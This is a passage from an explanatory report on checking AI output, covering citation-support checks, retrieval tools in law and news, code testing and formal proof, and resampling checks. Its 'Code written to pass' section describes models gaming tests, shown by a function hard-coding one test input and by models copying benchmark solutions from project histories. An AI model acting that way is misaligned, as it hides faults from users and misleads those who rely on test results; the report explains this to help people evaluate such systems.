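A support check compares a claim with the source cited for it. The checker gets the source's text, finds the passage most relevant to the claim, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or does not address it.

Suppose a model writes that researchers "identified 146,932 fabricated references in papers from 2025" and cites *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The paper exists, the citation details are correct, and the number appears in the abstract. But the number is an estimated excess projected to the end of the year, and the researchers did not identify that many individual references. A reader who searched the paper only for the number would miss this error.

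Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the comparison in a test called ALCE. A model trained to detect whether one text implies another checks each sentence against the passages it cites. ALCE's "citation recall" is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. Its "citation precision" penalises citations that add nothing, so a model cannot improve its score by citing everything. Both terms measure the answer's citations, not how well the check finds errors. On a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, even the best systems' answers lacked complete support about half the time.

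SourceCheckup applies a similar method to medicine. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, used it to test seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. The model that judged support agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

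Newer models still make unsupported claims. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search made them about as often as GPT-4o did on medical questions. But *HalluHard*'s questions are deliberately difficult, so newer models may still have improved.

Automatic support checks also make mistakes, especially when they are given too little of the source, as SAFE was when it judged research reports from search snippets. An abstract can mislead too, because the conditions on a result often appear only in the body of the paper. If the full text is behind a paywall, the checker may have to mark the claim as unchecked.

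### What each check costs per reference

The manual times below for checking a citation's existence and details are rough guesses. The other figures come from the studies already described. HALLMARK's prices are estimates based on list prices.

| Check | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Free and about 1 second for a DOI lookup | About 1 minute |
| Are the details right? | Under 1 cent and about 9 seconds for GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 2 to 3 minutes |
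| Does it support the claim? | $0.21 to $1.16 per claim for DeepFact-Eval | 3 to 5 minutes per claim, or about 25 for technical claims with repeated review |

The price of checking that references exist and that their details are correct matters little compared with the time spent on false alarms. If a person needs two minutes to resolve each flag, following up the flags in a list of 1,000 references, 2% of which contain errors, would take about two hours with Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than 16 with GPT-5.1 and database lookups. Checking the whole list by hand at the same pace would take about 33 hours. However, Gemini would miss about half of the errors.

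Skipping the follow-up on a flag is a poor way to save time when other people's work is at stake. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag amounts to an accusation against a named author, and they recommend using it only to prompt human review.

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes the most effort, and the effort grows with the number of claims because one reference may back several. Someone with limited time can look up every reference but read the sources only for the claims on which a decision depends.

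## Giving the model documents to answer from

Looking up claims and verifying citations both begin after the model has written its answer. Supporters of retrieval would rather prevent the errors. If a program first finds the right documents and gives them to the model, the model can take a date or a condition from the text instead of recalling it, which should reduce errors. Checking should also take less work, because the user can compare each claim with a passage already at hand.

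Retrieval clearly helps with recent events, which a model cannot know from its training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 97% with web search and fell to between 51% and 61% without it. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%.

A Thomson Reuters executive claimed in 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its Westlaw product. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

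### How retrieval works

A retrieval program first splits the documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them. A keyword index lists the words in each passage. A semantic index stores each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the program searches the index, ranks the passages by how well they match, and puts the best few into the prompt with the question. The model then writes an answer that, ideally, cites the passage that supports each claim.

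A passage can match a query well and still be irrelevant. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's chatbot, for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it described a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. The researchers suspect that the search matched on the word "judge", which occurs nine times in the short text, and on the plaintiff's name, William Luther.

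An AI agent can also search the live web. It writes its own queries, opens pages that look promising and searches again if they don't answer the question. The user doesn't have to build an index, and the results can include this morning's news. However, nobody has vetted the pages, and the same question may lead to different ones tomorrow. The owner of a fixed collection chooses what goes in, but has to fill its gaps and remove outdated documents.

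Unvetted sources are a problem on political topics. In September 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard audited 168 chatbot answers about US elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has an interest in the result because it sells reliability labels for news sources.

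Searching by hand isn't necessarily safer, though. In a test by NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR, chatbots avoided repeating foreign propaganda better than search engines did, as Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Four points of failure

Retrieval can go wrong on questions like this one from the legal study: "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" The US Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Casey* (1992) and overruled it in *Dobbs* (2022), so it no longer applies under the US Constitution.

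If the search finds nothing relevant, for example because the collection holds only contract law, the model has to decline or answer from memory. An answer from memory could be out of date, because the model's training text probably includes a great deal from the thirty years when *Casey* was law.

The search may find the wrong document. Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Casey* and answered as if the old *Casey* standard still applied.

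The model may misread the right document. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, cited three articles that discussed the reversal of *Casey*, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. It still answered that *Casey*'s undue burden standard applies before a fetus is viable.

The answer may also include claims that the document doesn't support. A model given only the text of *Dobbs* might explain the decision correctly and then add the number of states that have banned abortion since. The number might be right, but the 2022 decision cannot support it.

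Wrong documents are especially common in law because sources go out of date and apply only in certain places. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must apply as well as exist, and that whether it applies depends on its date, jurisdiction and status. A search that ranks passages only by similarity ignores all three.

### Legal research tools

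Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before the main test so that they could not pick questions to suit a conclusion. They graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points. The last column below leaves out incomplete answers.

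| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI had as low a hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, while the other two tools could search cases and statutes.

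Retrieval did help, since GPT-4 hallucinated more often without documents. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates in everyday legal work may be lower. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to contain an error.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as mistaking a defendant's statement for the court's ruling, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Westlaw much less than Lexis+ AI.

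These products have changed since 2024, but newer systems still make such errors. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models, on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

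GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rates, at 8.3% on the civil code and 20.1% on the EU regulation. Switching to semantic search raised GPT-5's rates to 22.0% and 36.2% but lowered GPT-4's on both. A team therefore has to test a search method with the model it plans to use.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Das and colleagues report that 16.6% of GPT-5's answers contained a contradicted claim when it used keyword search on the civil code. That is twice the share they report as containing any unsupported or contradicted claim, which is impossible if they measured both in the same way.

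### Searching the web and reading a given document

*HalluHard* took most of its legal questions from the Stanford study. For its research questions, *HalluHard* reports how often references and content failed with and without web search.

| Model | Web search | Reference failed | Content failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
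| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the reference failures for both GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5. It reduced unsupported content much less, particularly for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model can cite a paper correctly from its title and summary, but it usually needs the full text to support a detailed claim. GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers and Opus 4.5 more encyclopedic pages, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

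Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation, because the model built on its own earlier text. Starting a new conversation after a bad citation may therefore be better than asking a follow-up question.

FACTS Grounding, a test by Google researchers, gives the model a document and asks for a long answer based only on it, so the model doesn't need to search. The original version had 1,719 examples, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Other language models judge whether each response addresses the request and stays within the document.

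*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a second version of the benchmark with improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, so about a quarter of its responses failed even though it had the right document. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Two newer models scored below their predecessors, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% and GPT-5.1 at 50.0%.

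Developers have since replaced all of these models. The score also counts whole responses rather than individual claims, so the share of unsupported claims was probably much smaller. Still, a perfect search engine would not have prevented these failures.

### Answers about the news

For news, finding the right source seems to be harder than answering from it. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, though it had also generated the questions. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On a smaller sample without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average.

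In the study summarized in *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, retrieval caused more than 70% of the errors. Failed searches accounted for 38.8% of errors, and sources on the right topic with the wrong details accounted for 32.7%. Some errors in the second group may not be real mistakes, because news outlets often report different figures and the researchers counted only the BBC's version as correct.

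Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Accuracy ranged from 19% to 70% on questions containing a false detail, such as the wrong person or date, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A user who misremembers a story may therefore get a confident answer about something that never happened.

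The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), says that almost half had a significant problem, a third had serious sourcing problems and a fifth had major inaccuracies. The last figure is the closest to an error rate, since the journalists also marked answers down for missing context or for mixing opinion with fact.

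The assistants may even have had better access than usual. According to Search Engine Journal, many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

Outdated pages cause errors too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes chatbots presenting old information as current and applying one UK nation's rules to all four.

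### Following the trail

Retrieval makes errors less common and provides sources, but it does not check the answer. Someone must still compare the answer with the sources. Even with web search, nothing in Claude Opus 4.5's answers marked which claims were hallucinated. Because retrieval leaves fewer errors to find, a larger share of the flags from any later check will be false.

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the linked sources, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Professionals can skip this step too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes filings that came before a federal court in October 2026. The person who wrote them admitted relying on Westlaw's AI for some legal points and not checking those points.

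A reader who follows the citations can check whether each cited passage supports its claim. This catches misreadings and unsupported additions, but it is less effective at revealing a failed search, because the citations lead only to documents that the search found. An answer can also match an outdated document perfectly, so the reader has to check the document's date and status, and sometimes search separately for anything newer.

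Citations can also be missing from the claims that most need checking. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found answers from Westlaw's tool that included a rule from an overruled case but didn't cite the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If most of an answer has citations, the claims without them are a good place to start checking.

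### What a collection costs

Setting up a document collection requires gathering the documents, removing duplicates, recording dates and other details, building the index, and testing it on questions with known answers. Live web search avoids nearly all of this work.

Upkeep depends on how quickly the documents change, because somebody has to add new versions and remove or label old ones. Thomson Reuters advertised that more than 650 lawyers wrote and edited the roughly 90,000 resources behind Ask Practical Law AI. That is an extreme case, and the tool still gave incomplete answers to most of the test questions.

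Each query costs little by comparison. The web searches for the automatic judge in *HalluHard* cost about a cent per answer. The model must also read what the search returns, and at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a 32,000-token document adds about six cents. Tracing ten claims to their sources at three minutes each takes half an hour of a person's time, which is worth far more than either amount.

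A collection is worth setting up when people will ask many questions about the same documents. In an invented example, a collection takes 40 hours to set up and four hours a month to maintain, and saves five minutes of searching per question. That is 88 hours of work in the first year, so the collection would have to answer 1,056 questions, or about 20 a week, to save as much time as it took.

Fewer questions justify setting up a document collection if errors would have serious consequences or if the documents are private and web search cannot reach them. If nobody will keep the documents current, live search is usually better for rules and prices that change. Someone with a few questions about one contract can paste it into the prompt.

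## Running, testing and proving code

A person can check code by running it, whereas checking prose requires judging whether a source supports a sentence. Many programmers trust the result of a run more than any reading of the code. Tidy variable names and confident comments may sway a reader, but they don't affect what the computer does. Anyone else can run the same code on the same input and see the same result.

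Running code checks it only on the inputs somebody chose, though, and somebody has to know the right answer for each. Programmers can reduce these limits in several ways, and the more powerful ones generally take more effort.

### A function with a boundary bug

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that works out how many pages a website needs to display a list of items. The model writes:

```python
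def page_count(items: int, per_page: int) -> int:
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. With 25 items and 10 per page, the function counts two full pages and adds one for the remaining five items, which gives 3. With 20 items it also gives 3, although two pages are enough. The function is wrong whenever the items fill the pages exactly. Programmers call this a boundary bug because it appears only at the edge between one case and the next.

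The easiest check is to compile the code, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. Compilation fails if the code breaks the language's grammar. A type checker then checks that the kinds of value each function accepts and returns, such as whole numbers or text, match how the rest of the program uses them. `page_count` passes both checks, which shows that its grammar is valid and its types match, but not that 3 was the right number.

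Type checking can miss even invented options. Python's standard function for reading JSON accepts extra named options and passes them on, so a type checker would not flag the made-up `ignore_comments=True` described earlier. The error appears only when that line runs.

A static analyser also checks code without running it, by searching for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a password in the code or a database query that includes text a user typed. It might warn that `per_page` could be zero, but it would not normally flag the `+ 1`, since many correct functions add one. A clean report means only that the analyser found none of the patterns on its list.

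### Examples and unit tests

Running `page_count(25, 10)` returns 3, which is correct. This shows that the code works on this computer for one input. As with the median function earlier, an ordinary input like this one doesn't reveal the bug.

A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code and compares the output with the expected answer. A test suite collects many of them, so a programmer can repeat them all after each change:

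```python
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3
assert page_count(7, 10) == 1
assert page_count(101, 10) == 11
```

All three tests pass. An experienced tester would add a case where the items fill the pages exactly, `page_count(20, 10) == 2`, and this one fails. Passing the suite shows that the function is right for the inputs tested, but how far we can trust it on other inputs depends on how well the tester chose those tests.

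Many teams measure a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions such as "if the list is empty". The first test alone gives `page_count` 100% line coverage. Low coverage is a useful warning because it shows which code no test has run, but tests with high coverage can still pass when the code gives a wrong answer.

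### Generating the inputs

In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule that every answer must obey, and a tool generates the inputs. For page counts, the rule could be:

(pages − 1) × per_page < items ≤ pages × per_page

The right half requires room for every item, and the left half requires at least one item on the last page. The left half fails for 20 items because 2 × 10 is not less than 20.

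If the tool picks between 1 and 1,000 items and a page size between 1 and 100 at random, the number of items is an exact multiple of the page size about 5% of the time. A run of 100 tries would miss the bug about once in 200 runs. But with a fixed page size of 1,000 and up to a million items, only one input in 1,000 is an exact multiple, and 100 tries would miss the bug about 90% of the time. Testers therefore often add boundary cases by hand.

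The rule matters as much as the inputs. The faulty function satisfies the right-hand half of the rule on every input, because an extra page still leaves room for every item. A tester who wrote only that half would see no failure, however many inputs they generated.

Fuzzing also generates inputs automatically, but it usually looks for crashes rather than wrong answers. A coverage-guided fuzzer makes a small change to an input, runs the program, and keeps the new input if it reached code that earlier inputs did not. It can repeat this thousands of times a second. Given `page_count`, it would probably soon try a page size of zero, which crashes the function, but it would never report the blank page.

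Fuzzers can also miss crashes for years. *Following Dragons* (Luu, Pasdar and colleagues, 2026) describes one in PHP, a programming language that runs millions of websites. PHP had been fuzzed continuously for several years, and its test suite already set the option involved to −1 and to an empty value, but the crash needed an odd value such as "9690x-D". Trying different values only ran code that had already been run, so the fuzzer got no signal that it was getting closer. The team used developers' code review comments to direct the fuzzer to values that deserved attention, and found 46 previously unknown bugs in PHP.

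### Comparing with a reference program

Sometimes another program already does the same job, perhaps an old system that the new code will replace. The programmer can then run both on the same inputs and look for differences, without working out any expected answers. If no such program exists, a slow and simple version may do:

```python
def slow_page_count(items, per_page):
    pages = 0
    while items > 0:
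        items -= per_page
        pages += 1
    return pages
```

This version fills one page at a time until no items remain. A computer can compare the two functions for every list length up to 1,000 and every page size up to 100 in about a second. They give different results whenever the number of items is an exact multiple of the page size.

If a new program's output matches a reference program's, the new one is as good as the reference on the inputs tested. The comparison won't reveal a bug that both programs share, such as the same blank page, and it will report a deliberate improvement as a failure.

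The two functions also differ on an empty list, for which the slow version returns 0 pages and the model's returns 1. Either could be right, because some websites show a single page with the words "no results". The user's request didn't cover this case, and running the code can't show which result the user wanted.

### Tests check what their author thought of

The main weakness of testing is that cases nobody considered go unchecked, because every expected answer and every rule comes from someone's idea of what the code should do. If a model wrote both the code and the tests, it may have misunderstood the request the same way in both.

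A June 2026 experiment shows that tests can find many more bugs when their writer knows where to look. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write tests for 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A test detected a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. The model's tests detected 20 of the 29 bugs (69.0%), while the projects' general-purpose, human-written tests detected 5 (17.2%).

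The human and model tests had similar coverage. The human tests ran 84.8% of lines and 75.2% of branches, compared with 88.5% and 82.1% for the model's. These are averages over 52 tasks, including 23 outside the 29 bugs, so they don't quite show equal coverage on the same code. Still, coverage alone would have given a team little reason to prefer either set.

The experiment doesn't show that models write better tests than people. The model received a description of each bug and the code change that fixed it, whereas the human tests predated the bug or had nothing to do with it. The selection rules also required at least one failing test in the project before the fix, so the 17.2% presumably excludes tests that developers had aimed at those bugs. Vathana and colleagues recommend the method for the narrower job of writing a test alongside a bug fix, so that the bug can't return unnoticed.

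One example is a function that converts subtitle times to seconds. The human-written test used inputs such as "10", "3.5" and "7s". The model's test also used ".5s", with an expected result of 0.5, but according to its comments this was only an assumption that the subtitle format allows a time without a leading zero. If the format doesn't allow that, the error is in the test rather than the code.

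### Tests that give the wrong verdict

Some test suites used to compare models accept faulty code, which lowers the detection rate, and some reject correct code, which raises the false-alarm rate.

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, added many more tests to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Some solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The extended set, HumanEval+, no longer distinguishes between the best models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that scores on it are near the maximum and that it is probably contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training.

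SWE-bench Verified uses larger tasks, 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code without seeing the tests, which come from the developers' own fixes. Three experts reviewed each problem before it went into the set, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems.

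In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One suite imported a function, `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that named the function differently failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

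The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones a model often failed. Even if the other 362 problems have no serious flaws, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, do. Yet according to Kadam, the leading system scored 97% by September 2026. It therefore failed only 15 problems and passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but memory more likely explains many of these passes. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

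OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Human reviewers found that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found the same main problem in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445.

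These benchmarks took their tests from real projects, where developers wrote them to protect a particular fix. They are less reliable for checking a different solution. A team that asks a model to rewrite working code could have the same problem if its tests depend on how the old code was organised.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject code even when it passes good tests. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 model-written changes to three Python projects. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

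To make that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know who had written what, accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

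The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem, which were real errors that the tests had missed. As the 68% figure shows, they also sometimes rejected work over problems that other maintainers would have accepted.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so current models may do better.

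Tests of what a program does may also fail to show whether an attacker can misuse it. Kadam tested thirteen current models and reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark based on real projects.

### Code written to pass

Developers often train models by rewarding code that passes tests. Code that passes without doing the job earns the same reward, so models sometimes learn to satisfy the test and not the task. A crude version of `page_count` shows how:

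```python
def page_count(items: int, per_page: int) -> int:
    if items == 20 and per_page == 10:
        return 2
    return items // per_page + 1
```

This function passes all four unit tests above, including the one that exposed the bug, but it is still wrong for 30 items. A model that can edit the test files could also delete the failing test.

Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The copied solutions may well have been correct, but they were not evidence that the models could solve other problems.

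Static analysers are open to the same abuse. In one of Kadam's experiments, a program repeatedly sent an analyser's warnings back to the model that had written the code. The number of warnings fell, but a second model rated the code lower for every model tested. The loop also cut HumanEval+ scores by up to 9.94 percentage points for the two models that had started with the most correct code. There was no clear loss on programming contests held after the models' training ended, so the damage may be specific to HumanEval+. Even so, it makes sense to rerun the tests after a model changes code to remove an analyser's warnings.

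A team can make it harder for a model to game the tests by hiding some of them. Random inputs also help, since the model can't prepare answers to them in advance. If a model changes the tests as well as the code, someone should check why.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers all inputs, not just the ones tested. The programmer writes a precise statement about the code, and a person or a model writes a proof of it. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic.

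The page rule from earlier can serve as the statement. If *p* is the page size, the number of items is *qp* + *r*, where *q* is the number of full pages and *r* is the number of items left over, with 0 ≤ *r* < *p*. The function returns *q* + 1.

- Every item has a place if *qp* + *r* ≤ (*q* + 1)*p*. This is always true, because *r* is less than *p*.
- The last page isn't empty if *qp* < *qp* + *r*. This is true only when *r* is greater than 0.

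The second proof fails exactly when the division leaves no remainder, so the attempt reveals the bug and shows that the function breaks this rule in no other case. Replacing the calculation with `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page` fixes it. But a programmer who stated only the first condition would get a valid proof and still have the bug.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 raised this issue on a much larger scale. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least roughly 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ greater than zero.

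On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). Because √log *n* keeps growing, this is less than 2^(δ*n*) for large enough *n*, however small δ is.

Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But the kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people care about. For example, the formal statement could have claimed only that there is a fast program for each value of *n*, when it should have claimed that one program is fast for all of them. The weaker claim is trivial, since a program for a single value of *n* could store every answer in a table.

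People therefore have to read the statement. The day after the announcement, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still below exponential, so it is enough to refute the hypothesis. The Lean proof does not cover the faster running time in the paper, which depends on the written argument.

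Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as stating that AI models had compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The Lean kernel's check of the theorem doesn't depend on that comparison, but a reader who wants to know whether the printed argument matches the Lean proof has to rely on the models or repeat the comparison.

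A true theorem about an algorithm may also have little practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's faster algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to save time.

### What each level costs

The times below are rough guesses for a short function in an existing project, except where the table mentions larger programs.

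| Check | Preparing it | Running it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and type-checking | Almost nothing if the code declares its types | Seconds |
| Static analysis | A few minutes, plus time to sort the warnings | Seconds |
| One example | 1 minute | Seconds |
| Unit tests | 10 to 20 minutes | Seconds |
| Property-based test | 15 to 30 minutes, mostly to find the right rule | Seconds |
| Fuzzing | Hours or days to connect a large program | Hours to weeks of computer time |
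| Comparison with a reference program | Minutes for a simple version, weeks for a whole system | Seconds, or weeks on live traffic |
| Formal proof | Hours for a short function, months or more for a large system | Seconds to hours |

Somebody also has to update tests whenever the intended behaviour changes. The model-written tests in Vathana's experiment averaged 31 lines, compared with 9.6 for the human-written ones, so they would take longer to read and revise.

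Formal proof has traditionally taken the most effort of these methods. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Software Testing* (Fingleton, Siavash and Moin, 2026) notes that teams typically reserve it for systems where a failure would endanger people or a critical mission. But models have greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's Lean verifications took 17 hours, whereas the traditional estimate was 40 hours for a single textbook page.

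In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. The results filled 249 pages and used about $2,000 of computing in total, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). At 40 hours per page, a person would have needed almost 10,000 hours to formalise them, or about five years of full-time work.

Those savings are smaller for ordinary software. A mathematical conjecture usually comes with a precise statement, but the rules for a payroll system may be spread over contracts, old code and the memories of the people who run it. Someone has to collect those rules and decide what the program should do in each case before anyone can prove that it does so.

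## Asking the model again, or asking a second model

A user can check an answer in seconds by asking the model the same question in a new conversation, or by asking a different model whether the answer is right. Neither method needs a source, as looking up a claim does, inputs with known answers, as testing code does, or a precise statement of what code should do, as proving it correct does. A program can run these checks on every answer a chatbot gives, including answers on subjects that no record covers.

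These checks take little effort and can still expose errors. If a model gives two different dates for the same event, the user knows that at least one is wrong without looking anything up. Models can also catch errors from memory. In the comparison of fact-checking programs described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 without search caught more unsupported claims than a program that ran 107 searches per answer.

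Nearly all the effort is computation, so it is easiest to state as a multiple of the computation needed for one answer. Asking a question ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking it once.

### Voting over several answers

A model's answers vary because the software that runs it picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely next piece, so asking again usually returns the same text. At higher temperatures, asking the same question repeatedly produces a sample of different answers.

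Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several worked solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. Wrong solutions tend to give different answers, while correct ones reach the same answer by different routes. On a set of school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%, using 40 times the computation of one solution. Current models solve nearly all of those problems at the first attempt, but the method suits any question with a short answer. The share of the vote also helps show how reliable an answer is, since one that wins with four votes out of ten deserves less trust than one that wins with nine.

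SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, can check a page of prose, where counting votes doesn't work. It samples several more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. In one version, a model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. If seven of ten samples don't, the sentence scores 0.7, and the user knows to check it early. In this version, a sample that merely omits a fact counts against it, so true but minor details can look suspicious.

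The original test used biographies written by GPT-3, in which about 73% of sentences contained an inaccuracy, so almost any flag would have high precision. The same check would have much lower precision on a current model's answers. With ten samples, the check requires generating about 11 answers and making ten short comparisons per sentence.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread across different meanings. For example, a user might ask why a small museum closed, and a program might sample ten answers, all worded differently.

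| Meaning | Examples | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | "It burned down", "A fire destroyed the building" | 6 | 0.6 |
| Flood | "Flood damage", "The river flooded it" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Lack of money | "The museum ran out of money" | 1 | 0.1 |

A model forms the groups by comparing the answers in pairs and putting two together if each implies the other. "It burned down" and "A fire destroyed the building" would go in the same group. "It closed after a disaster" would go in a separate one, because a disaster need not be a fire.

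If *p* is a group's share of the answers, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

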